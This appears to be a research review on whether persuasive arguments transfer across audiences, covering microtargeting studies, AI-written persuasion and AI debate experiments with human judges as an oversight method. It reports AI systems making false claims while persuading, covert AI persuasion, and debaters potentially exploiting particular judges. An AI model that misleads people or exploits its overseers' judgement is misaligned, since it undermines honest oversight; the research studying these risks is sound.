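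A separate team found much the same about COVID-19 vaccines, a subject on which partisan differences were extreme. For *Using General Messages to Persuade on a Politicized Scientific Issue*, Green, Druckman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 24,682 people in December 2020 and January 2021, just after American regulators approved the first vaccines. Some read no message. Others read that their doctor recommended the vaccine, that most scientists did, that taking it was patriotic, that it would prevent harm, or that most people they knew had taken it.

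Without a message, 22 per cent said they were "extremely unlikely" to get vaccinated, compared with 17 per cent with the doctor's recommendation and 19 per cent with the appeal to preventing harm. Neither party nor ideology made a systematic difference to how people responded, although earlier research had suggested that patriotism would appeal to conservatives and harm prevention to liberals. Household income made the most difference, mainly because fewer rich people were resistant in the first place, so there was less resistance for a message to reduce.

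There are exceptions, and in some of them groups respond very differently. Druckman (2023) reviews several in *Persuasive Political Targeting*. In one study, Coppock and Flores compared advertisements that were identical except for language. The Spanish version increased support for the candidate among bilingual viewers and reduced it among people who spoke only English. In another study, messages linking Black Lives Matter to feminist and LGBTQ+ groups reduced willingness to mobilise, particularly among Black men.

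In both cases people learn from the message whose side the speaker is on. Coppock's thesis is about information, so these results limit its scope more than they refute it. Information and group loyalty are harder to separate in a live argument, because a debater can give a judge good evidence and signal loyalty to a group in the same sentence.

*Safety Messaging Boosts Parental Vaccination Intention for Children Ages 5–11* (2022) is a more direct challenge, because its message was about safety, not allegiance. Among Republican parents, average intention to vaccinate was 1.10 in the control group and 3.13 among those who read a short safety message. Among Democratic parents, the averages were 2.60 and 2.87, a difference that could be due to chance. Such a large effect in one subgroup of one study needs replicating, especially since Green and colleagues found nothing similar in a much bigger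 sample.

Harukawa (2021) argues more broadly that studies reporting no effect of political advertisements may not have examined differences between viewers closely enough. Coppock and colleagues' list of unmeasured traits gives this criticism some support.

### When groups disagree about which message is best

Two groups can be equally persuadable and still respond best to different arguments. Suppose two messages change opinion by these invented amounts, in percentage points:

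| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Message B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Two messages, A and B, can both persuade Groups 1 and 2, with neither message stronger on average and neither group more persuadable, while A works better on Group 1 and B works better on Group 2. An experimenter who tested only Group 1 would then pick the wrong message for the other half of the audience. Hewitt and Tappin named this pattern in the title of their 2022 preprint, *Rank-heterogeneous effects of political messages*, which reports randomised survey experiments with 59 videos.

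The order of messages matters only if some are clearly stronger than others. The best evidence that they are comes from tests that campaigns ran for their own use. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) is based on the testing company Swayable's complete archive for candidate advertisements in the 2018 and 2020 American elections, which covered 146 experiments on 617 advertisements, with over 500,000 participants. Because the archive was complete, campaigns could not leave out embarrassing results. All the advertisements supported Democrats or attacked Republicans.

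| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

These standard deviations exclude sampling error, so they describe real differences between advertisements. In 2018, an advertisement one standard deviation above the average moved vote choice by 3.8 points, and one a standard deviation below moved it by 0.8. Both effects are small, but the first is nearly five times the second. This helps explain how Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, could conclude both that campaign messages have minimal effects on average and that one message may be many times more effective than another.

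Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code each advertisement's tone, messenger, emotional appeal and use of facts, among other features. Almost none of these features consistently predicted an advertisement's success across sets of elections. Campaigns could find the stronger advertisements by testing them, but general theories of persuasion were little help.

Hewitt and colleagues also repeated the analysis within each party and gender. Advertisements differed in strength within every subgroup, and average effects were somewhat larger for independents than for partisans. But this doesn't settle whether the *same* advertisements were strongest in each subgroup. For that, one needs the correlation *r* between a message's effect in one group and its effect in the other. If the effects follow a joint bell curve, the chance that two randomly chosen messages come out in the same order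 in both groups is

$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

| Correlation between groups | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.85 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

Even at a correlation of 0.95, one pair of messages in ten reverses order. Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, obtained nearly the same figures by simulating how often the better of two messages in a survey would also be better in a real campaign. Their best guess for the correlation between survey and campaign effects was 0.5, on thin evidence. In three collections of political videos, including Hewitt and Tappin's set of 59, the standard deviation of message effects was typically about as large as the average effect (a median ratio of 0.95).

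*r* between groups is hard to estimate because sampling error makes the groups' responses look less alike than they are. A researcher who ranks messages separately for Democrats and Republicans will find some pairs in opposite order even if the true rankings are identical. Splitting a few hundred viewers per advertisement by party increases the error.

*Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?* (2026) reports a reversal that its researchers had predicted, in which women responded better to an appeal to reciprocity and men to an appeal to authority. The study compared each health argument's effectiveness score with the average for all arguments among readers of the same gender. The appeal to reciprocity scored 0.46 above average among women and 0.81 below average among men. The appeal to authority scored 0.72 above average among men and almost exactly average among women. The evidence is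 slight, because the comparisons involved 47 people for reciprocity and 89 for authority, and the combination of gender and argument accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in scores.

Tests of targeted messaging provide indirect evidence. In one study that Druckman reviews, choosing messages by recipients' traits worked better than sending everyone the single best message. That could not happen if the same message worked best for every group. However, a second test found no such advantage.

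### Arguments written by AI

Experiments with AI-written arguments have so far produced more evidence about average effects than about differences between groups. The limited evidence on group differences mostly fits the view that an argument shifts different groups in the same direction by similar amounts.

In the two experiments of *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), an AI system argued against each participant's position. Attitudes moved 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the AI's arguments, except that a conversational technique called motivational interviewing had no clear effect on views about immigration. The experiments are evidence that arguing against people's views doesn't generally backfire, but they can't show that any single argument works on both sides of an issue, because the two sides read opposite arguments.

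One study in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. The 5,267 participants gave their views on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Neither the conversations nor the videos were clearly more persuasive, and the estimates were similar among participants who had initially opposed the advocated position.

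Other AI experiments tested whether groups respond differently to information about a message's source, rather than to the message itself. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The researchers tested whether party, education, age and prior knowledge changed the effect of the AI label, but a null result on that question would not show how much those traits changed the effect of the message. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that warning people of a chatbot's bias against their party made it less persuasive. The reduction was larger among Democrats, but the difference between parties could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40).

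The most realistic test had the smallest effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which two months of covert persuasion barely shifted opinion. The average effect could be near zero because nobody moved, or because the AI system won over some people and put off just as many others.

### What an average leaves open

Suppose that support for a claim is 50 per cent in the control group and 55 per cent among people who read an argument for it. These averages would be the same whether the argument won over 5 per cent of readers and changed no one else's mind, or won over 25 per cent and lost the support of 20 per cent.

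If the argument won over *a* per cent of readers and drove away *b* per cent, then *a* − *b* = 5. Everyone it drove away must be among the 45 per cent who opposed the claim after reading, so *b* lies between 0 and 45, and *a* between 5 and 50. The argument could therefore have changed the minds of as few as 5 per cent of readers or as many as 95 per cent.

Asking people for their opinion beforehand narrows this range a great deal. Suppose half the participants lean against the claim and half lean towards it, and support rises from 10 to 15 per cent in the sceptical half and from 90 to 95 per cent in the other. The argument can have driven away at most 10 per cent of the sceptics, because only 10 per cent would have supported the claim without it. In the favourable half, it can have driven away at most 5 per cent, because only 5 per cent oppose the claim after reading the argument. Across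 the whole sample, *b* is now at most 7.5 per cent instead of 45. Any trait that predicts opinion well also narrows the range, but prior opinion is usually the best predictor.

If people answer on a numerical scale before and after, their changes contain more information. Everyone drifts a little between two askings, including the control group. If this drift is unrelated to how a person responds to the argument, then

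$$\text{Var}(\text{effect}) = \text{Var}(\text{change})_{\text{message}} - \text{Var}(\text{change})_{\text{control}}$$

If everyone moved by the same amount, the right-hand side would be zero. A large positive value would mean that people responded very differently, even if the average had hardly moved. The calculation doesn't identify who responded in which way, and it fails if, for example, the people who drift most are also the easiest to persuade. The experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* had control groups and measured attitudes before and after, so data like theirs would support this estimate.

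Researchers can also try to predict each person's response from many traits at once. Green and colleagues did this with a generalised random forest, a machine-learning method that searches for combinations of traits that separate people who respond strongly to a message from people who respond weakly. It uses some participants to find these combinations and others to measure the effects, which guards against mistaking chance patterns for real ones. For each vaccine message, fewer than 5 per cent of people had a predicted effect significantly different from the average.

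That is stronger evidence of similar responses than a comparison of two parties, because the method also took account of race, gender, age, education, income and the severity of local outbreaks. But each person's predicted effect is an average for people with the same recorded traits. If two people match on every recorded trait and one is persuaded while the other is put off, the method gives both the same prediction.

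Two arguments may each raise support from 50 to 55 per cent by converting the same people or entirely different ones. Researchers can't tell which from the two treatment effects alone, but a third group that reads both arguments can help. Support in that group should reach 55 per cent if the converts are the same people and 60 per cent if they are all different, assuming that neither argument drives anyone away and that reading one doesn't change how people respond to the other.

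Coppock and colleagues had such a group in many of their weekly experiments, but with about 250 people in each condition, a difference in support has a standard error of roughly 4.5 points. Telling 55 per cent from 60 reliably would take about 1,500 people per condition. The method also relies on strong assumptions, because two arguments may work only in combination, or the second may undermine the first. For anyone choosing judges, the overlap between the people each argument convinces matters more than the average effect. It shows whether both arguments convince the same susceptible people or whether each judge has their own weak point or their own good reason to be convinced.

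### Equal shifts and opposite verdicts

Political beliefs strongly influenced how people rated arguments in Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiments, yet Democrats and Republicans often change their views by similar amounts in response to the same message. These results are compatible because a treatment effect measures how far a message shifts people's views, while a rating can also reflect the views they already held. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a policy works and another thinks there is an 80 per cent chance. If an argument for the policy raises both estimates by five points, the first person may still call it weak and the second may call it excellent.

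Parallel movement makes it unclear what such ratings measure. If people are less receptive to arguments they rate poorly, opponents of a claim should move less than its supporters. Perhaps a reader can dismiss an argument as poor and still be swayed by a fact in it. Or perhaps opponents are less receptive but have more room to move, and the two effects roughly cancel. An experiment with a control group could test these explanations by collecting both ratings and changes of opinion from the same people.

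The distinction matters when a judge must choose a side. If judges choose whichever answer they think more likely, the person at 25 and the person at 85 vote against each other both before and after the argument. A five-point shift changes the verdict only of someone who started between 45 and 50. Two groups may therefore respond identically to an argument but produce very different numbers of converts, because more people in one group started just below 50. Recording each judge's confidence before and after a debate, as Carro and colleagues did, lets researchers distinguish this from a real difference in how the judges responded.

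## Experiments that fit the argument to the listener

Tailoring means choosing or writing a message to fit known traits of the recipient. It can work better than the best single message only if different people respond best to different messages, so experiments on tailoring also test whether an argument that convinces one person convinces others.

### What tailoring can gain

Let τ be the effect of message *m* in group *g*, and *w* the group's share of the audience. The gain from tailoring is the average over groups of each group's best message, minus the effect of the best single message for all:

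$$G = \sum_g w_g \max_m \tau_{mg} \; - \; \max_m \sum_g w_g \tau_{mg}$$

Suppose two groups are the same size. Message A moves Group 1 by 4 points and Group 2 by 2, and message B moves them by 1 and 5. Sending everyone the same message, whether A or B, moves people by 3 points on average. Sending A to Group 1 and B to Group 2 raises the average to 4.5, a gain of 1.5 points, or 50 per cent.

G is zero whenever the same message is best in every group, even if the groups respond very differently. If A moved the groups by 6 and 2 points and B moved them by 3 and 1, Group 1 would be three times as persuadable as Group 2, but A would still be the best message for both. G can't be negative, because someone who knows all the effects can always send everyone the best single message. If tailored messages really do worse than a general one, whoever tailored them misjudged the audience.

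Researchers don't always compare tailored messages with the best single message. Add to the first example a message C that moves nobody, and the same tailored campaign looks quite different depending on the comparison:

| Tailored messages (4.5 points) compared with | Effect of the comparison | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| The best single message | 3 | 1.5 |
| A, B or C at random | 2 | 2.5 |
| The other group's best message | 1.5 | 3 |

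Only the top row measures G. The comparison with a random message also includes the benefit of avoiding C, which a campaign could do without knowing anything about its audience. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, made this comparison with five advertisements against Joe Biden, so an advantage for targeting in that study could come partly from dropping the weak advertisements. The comparison with the other group's message includes the harm of a bad fit as well as the benefit of a good one, so it overstates what a campaign would gain. It does show how much less persuasive an argument chosen for one judge could be to another.

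### Why the gain needs new people

Researchers can only estimate each message's effect, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high by chance. Suppose ten messages each move everyone by exactly 3 points, so tailoring can't help. Researchers test all ten in four equal groups, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 1 point. The highest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the best message in each group will appear to move people by about 4.5 points. Averaging each message's estimates over all four groups halves the standard error, so the best single message will appear to move people by about 3.8 points. Tailoring will therefore seem to add almost 0.8 points by chance alone.

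Using more information about the audience to divide it into smaller groups makes the illusion worse. If the researchers split the same participants into 16 groups, the standard error in each group doubles and the apparent gain rises to 2.3 points. They can avoid this by choosing the messages using one set of people and measuring their effects on another. In this example, the tailored messages and the single best message would then both average 3 points.

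Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) fitted arguments to listeners in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. MIT News describes the design in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. The researchers ran survey experiments on two policies, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 and universal basic income. In the first stage, more than 23,000 people either received basic information about a policy or watched one of many video advertisements about it. The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on the results to predict which advertisement would work best on which people.

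In the second stage, more than 5,000 other people were shown either the basic information, the advertisement that had done best overall, one picked at random, or one that the model selected for someone with their traits. Selecting on a single trait, such as party affiliation, was about 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. The model wasn't fitted to these people's responses, so lucky estimates from the first stage can't explain the advantage. Errors in the first stage probably affected the targeted choices more than the choice of the best overall advertisement, because each targeted choice was based on fewer people's responses, so the true G could be larger.

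This is the best evidence in the literature that the most persuasive message can differ between groups. But the advantage of targeting appeared mainly for one of the two policies. It was also smaller in a second experiment, in which the researchers chose which issue to raise with each person instead of how to argue for a given policy. If the best single advertisement moves opinion by only 2 points, a 70 per cent advantage adds just 1.4 points.

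Fitting the argument to up to four traits, including ideology, age and moral values, gave no further benefit. Perhaps people's responses differed by only one trait, or perhaps finer differences existed but 23,000 people were too few to reveal them.

### Messages written for one reader

Tappin and colleagues chose from a fixed set of advertisements, but a language model can write a new message for every reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested such messages on 8,587 Americans. Participants first reported ten traits, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote most of them an argument of about 200 words on one of four issues. It received between one and nine real traits for some participants, false traits for others, and no traits for a third group, for whom it wrote the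 most persuasive message it could. A control group read nothing.

The table shows how far each kind of message moved support, in percentage points.

| Issue | True traits | General message | False traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

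On average, tailored messages did no better than general ones, and the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.23). On China and NATO, the general message did significantly better. Giving GPT-4 more traits to tailor to made little difference (0.13 points per trait, p = 0.20).

The NATO results are the most informative. Messages tailored to the reader's real traits beat messages tailored to someone else's by almost 5 points, so the fit mattered a good deal. But a message that wasn't tailored to anyone did better than either. When tailoring, GPT-4 may have replaced some of its strongest arguments with ones that suited the reader's supposed tastes.

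Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most persuasive case may depend on the issue rather than the audience. They also suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or reduce a varied group such as Democrats to a single stereotype. If GPT-4 did either, a better-informed writer could still have gained from tailoring. The experiment measures GPT-4's skill at tailoring in July 2023, so it sets no upper limit on G.

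Other experiments comparing tailored messages with good general ones have had similarly modest results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports that messages customised to the reader were not demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic appeals in one study but not in the other. The paper attributes this to the fact that people wrote for their own demographic group in the successful study but had to address several groups in the other. In both studies, appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones, so an argument tailored to one listener can be less persuasive to another than a general argument would be.

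### A debate experiment and its correction

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) did more than any other study to suggest that AI systems can exploit personal data. The researchers assigned each of 900 people a side on one of 30 propositions, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person then argued for about ten minutes with another participant or with GPT-4. In some debates the opponent knew the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

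The researchers compared every condition with debates between two people without personal data. When GPT-4 had personal data about its opponent, it raised the odds that the opponent would agree with it more by 81 per cent (95 per cent interval 26 to 161). Without the data, it raised them by 22 per cent, which could be chance. Human debaters did no better with the data than without it.

The fact that one result is significant and the other isn't doesn't show that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive. Showing that requires a direct comparison between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The original article reported that this difference was significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error. In the corrected analysis, the data raised the odds by 49 per cent, with an interval from −3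 to +128 per cent (p = 0.07). They now urge caution about attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalisation alone.

Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the corrected estimate is compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one. It therefore doesn't conflict with the null results from much bigger experiments. The general version of GPT-4 was also a fairly weak comparison, because the researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage. Knowing which point to make may help more when an argument has to be that short.

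### Personal data against other sources of persuasive power

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had enough participants to measure a small effect. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues.

The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They put the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it into the model's instructions, trained models on past conversations together with the same kind of information and nine demographic and political traits, or used a reward model to select replies. The reward model used all this information to predict how far each of at least 12 candidate replies would change the person's belief, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted change.

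| Change to the AI system | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information, all three methods combined | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| A reward model selecting replies (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

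Using personal information increased persuasion, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64 points, but never by more than one point in any experiment or with any method. The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personalisation added about a twentieth. Each extra checkable claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. If that relationship is causal, personalisation added about as much persuasion as one or two more claims.

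Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and personal data moved opinion by 15.9 points. To guard against the inflated estimates described above, they used cross-fitting, which selects the best conditions in one part of the data and measures their effect in another.

The AI systems were persuasive mostly because of qualities that should carry over from one listener to another. But arguments that carry over aren't always sound. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Judges may share a tendency to be persuaded by many confident claims, even when some are false, and a second judge would then do little to correct the first.

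The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also used a general strategy of supplying information. They compared AI systems with ordinary people, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than the elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. When the researchers limited an AI system to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it tied with debaters who had been coached.

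Hackenburg and colleagues also divided the listeners by 14 demographic, political and psychological variables, which produced 49 subgroups. The AI systems had a significant advantage over humans in 45 of them. Only prior opinion and prior knowledge of the issue clearly changed the size of the advantage. It was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th, perhaps because people who already agreed more had less room to move. These results show that an AI system can be more persuasive than skilled people with very different listeners without a separate strategy for each kind. However, the comparison didn't test tailoring, and a consistent advantage doesn't mean that the same individual arguments worked on everyone.

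### What psychology and health research adds

Few AI experiments have tested tailoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly personalised the messages. Psychologists have studied tailoring for decades as "message matching", and their results look more favourable.

*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 702 experiments, which had 206,482 participants in total. In each, researchers matched messages to people's goals, values or other motives. For example, an appeal for volunteers might stress networking to people who want to make contacts, and benefits to society to people with altruistic aims. The average correlation between matching and persuasion was 0.20. If persuasion follows a bell curve,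 someone who got a matched message would be more persuaded than someone in a comparison group about 61 per cent of the time. For other kinds of matching, such as by age or beliefs about risk, correlations have usually been below 0.10, which corresponds to 56 per cent or less.

Much of the difference from the AI experiments may come from what the matched messages were compared with. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found the largest effects in studies that compared them with messages that conflicted with people's motives, as in the bottom row of the invented example. Effects were also larger when researchers created the motive themselves than when they measured an existing one, and campaigns and debaters usually have to work with existing motives.

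*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports four studies of political advertisements matched to personality. The studies measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, not whether their opinions changed, and matching had small but consistent effects. The size of the benefit depended heavily on the comparison. In a simulation based on the results, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match brought another 2,490 people in every 100,000 past the midpoint of the rating scale, while moving from the worst match to the best brought another 11,405.

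*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, another study of ratings, found large differences both between people and between messages. Participants chose between AI-written messages, one suited to people high in a given personality trait and the other to people low in it. Those high in the trait leaned further towards the matching message in 16 of 18 tests, by 0.27 to 0.68 standard deviations. But in 13 of the 18, participants as a whole also leaned towards one version, by 0.18 to 0.74 standard deviations. On some topics, nearly everyone favoured the same style, whatever their personality.

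Publication bias could inflate these averages, because small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* checked for this bias in studies of messages encouraging exercise among people who have, or are at risk of, long-term illnesses. One method, trim-and-fill, adds the studies that seem to be missing and recalculates the average. The recalculated effect size for tailored over general messages was 0.225, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.447. A second method, the Egger test, checks whether less precise studies report larger effects. It suggested that they did (p = 0.02), but neither method is reliable with only ten studies.

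In the same meta-analysis, tailored messages had a smaller estimated advantage over no message (0.139) than over a general message, which is a reason for caution. Taken literally, this would mean that general advice to exercise is worse than no advice. More likely, the two sets of studies differed or the estimates are too imprecise to compare.

Even with a reliable average, a persuader couldn't know what would work in the next case. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies of choices such as whether to tell a story or to adapt a message to the audience's culture. The average effect was typically a correlation of about 0.10. They also calculated prediction intervals, the ranges in which a new study's effect is likely to fall. These usually included both positive and negative values,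 even when the researchers specified the conditions in which a choice was supposed to work. Rules about what suits a given audience are therefore unreliable, which helps explain why Tappin and colleagues gained more by testing actual advertisements than GPT-4 did by guessing from a list of traits.

### How much the tailor knows

A small gain from tailoring can also mean that the known traits are the wrong ones. Take two messages that are equally strong on average, and suppose that each one's judge-specific persuasiveness (γ in the rating model) varies independently between people along a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Someone who knew every person's γ and always chose the better message would gain σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. If the known traits explain only a share *R*² of the variation in γ, the gain is

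$$G = \frac{R\,\sigma_\gamma}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

Tailoring arguments to traits that explain 4 per cent of the variation yields a fifth of the possible gain. Individuals could therefore differ considerably in which arguments convince them even if tailoring by age, education and party achieved almost nothing.

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues count against a large hidden gain. Their AI systems received each person's own reasons for their opinion, which are much closer to γ than demographic data, and the benefit was still below one point. But the systems were holding conversations, so even one with no personal data could learn a listener's objections from their replies and answer them. The comparison condition therefore probably involved some tailoring. Conversations were also 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single written message, which may be partly because they adapt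 to the listener and partly because they have more room for information.

A debater in an oversight scheme could know a judge even better if its training rewards were based on thousands of that judge's verdicts. Warning the judge may not remove the debater's advantage. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people warnings alongside political advertisements matched to their personality, and the matched advertisements kept their persuasive advantage. Judges also can't easily tell which arguments would work only on them. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that people are bad at setting aside their own reaction to an advertisement when they estimate how it will affect people unlike them.

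## AI debate experiments with human judges

Debate experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can measure accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, as well as how far a judge's opinion moved. They can also compare judges who read a debate with judges who hear only one side or nothing at all. Accuracy matters a great deal for oversight, but it differs from transfer, which is whether an argument that convinces one judge also convinces others. The experiments so far provide much more evidence about accuracy than about transfer.

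### Judging a story without reading it

The best-known result is from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had never read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a language model from 2023, had the full story and debated for three rounds, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong answer. Each argument could be at most 150 words. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation as genuine or unverified.

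Human judges chose the correct answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after a consultancy, and 60 per cent when they saw only the question and the two answers. Model judges scored 76, 54 and 48 per cent under the same three conditions. Letting the human judges question the debaters between rounds did not change their accuracy.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had tested the same task with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their 19 participants, who took turns debating and judging, were 12 members of New York University's debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78 per cent of the time after a debate and 80 per cent after a consultancy, so debate had no advantage.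 GPT-4 repeated its quotations and was poor at defending wrong answers.

Two studies by Parrish and colleagues in 2022 found no significant benefit from debate on questions from the same collection. Michael and colleagues point to several differences. In the Parrish studies, debates ended after one or two turns, so debaters faced little criticism. Judges could also skim the story for 90 seconds and may have learned more from that than from the arguments. In the later experiments, judges learned about the story only from the debaters.

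Much of the benefit seems to depend on this hidden text. When Khan and colleagues gave model judges the same information as the debaters, debate did worse on most tests than just asking the model for an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise describes smaller gains over consultancy in earlier work on mathematics, coding and logic.

The hidden text also makes it harder to learn about transfer, because judges started with almost no opinions. In 91 per cent of the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening estimate was between 45 and 55 per cent, so prior belief, which strongly divided readers in the rating studies, could hardly affect the verdicts. Judges could also rely on undisputed evidence. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81 per cent said they decided mostly on the quotations. The task therefore removed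 much of the judge-specific persuasiveness (γ in the rating model) that one would expect in a debate about gun control or abortion.

### How much the judges differed

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through a company that supplies paid annotators, and used 21 of them. After a week of training, each recruit judged 24 questions without seeing the answers. The researchers then dropped the quarter who agreed least with the group's consensus, and anyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality.

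This way of choosing judges was reasonable, because selecting them by accuracy would have required knowing the right answers, which nobody does in real oversight. But it also kept the people most likely to disagree with the others out of the main experiment, so any measure of disagreement among the remaining 21 judges probably understates disagreement among the general public.

The excluded judges were probably just less accurate on this task. When the researchers later checked the answers, ranking recruits by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement. One would expect this when each question has one right answer and nobody has a stake in it. On a politically contested question, the same filter could remove judges who hold a reasonable minority view.

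Accuracy varied less among the 21 judges in debate than in consultancy. Almost all of the extra variation came from consultancies in which the AI system argued for the wrong answer. A plausible explanation is that the judge in these consultancies has to find the flaw in the argument alone, which some people do better than others, whereas in a debate the opponent points it out. Accuracy also varied less from question to question in debate, but the difference was smaller.

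Chance accounts for some of this pattern. Each judge saw about 24 debates and 24 consultancies. If all the judges were equally good, their accuracy would still vary with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the true accuracy and *n* the number of cases. That comes to 6.6 percentage points for debate (*p* = 0.88) and 8.5 for consultancy (*p* = 0.78). It is larger still for dishonest consultancies, since each judge saw only about 12. Khan and colleagues show the raw variation without subtracting this part, so the true differences between judges are smaller than they look, and so may be the gap between debate and consultancy.

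In Michael and colleagues' study, the two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, but they were the best two of 19, so luck probably helped. The researchers used a statistical model to separate skill from luck, and estimated that judges' skill in human debates had a variance of 0.2 on the log-odds scale. On that estimate, an average judge would be right about 86 per cent of the time, a judge one standard deviation better about 90 per cent, and a judge one standard deviation worse about 79 per cent. These differences are real but modest. They are differences in overall accuracy, and don't show which debates each judge gets wrong.

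### Judges who started with opposing beliefs

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues comes closer to the question of transfer, because it brought in judges with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19. The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and chose 34 of each kind. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them. (The researchers also used claims about climate change, but only with model judges.)

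The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2 | 71.1 | +6.9 |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0 | 69.0 | +7.0 |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4 | 55.9 | −7.5 |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3 | 64.3 | +5.0 |

Debate made both mainstream judges and sceptics about seven points more accurate than their initial beliefs. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. That lead is the basis for the claim in the paper's abstract that debate helped mainstream judges most. The difference between the groups is uncertain, because a test of whether debate's lead depended on belief gave p = 0.13.

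Mainstream judges were especially vulnerable when the consultant argued against their initial answer. Their accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent in these sessions, while that of sceptics rose from 59.8 to 65.4. When the consultant was right and the judge wrong, similar shares of both groups switched to the right answer (78 per cent of mainstream judges and 72 per cent of sceptics). But when the consultant was wrong and the judge right, 61 per cent of mainstream judges gave up their answer, compared with 39 per cent of sceptics.

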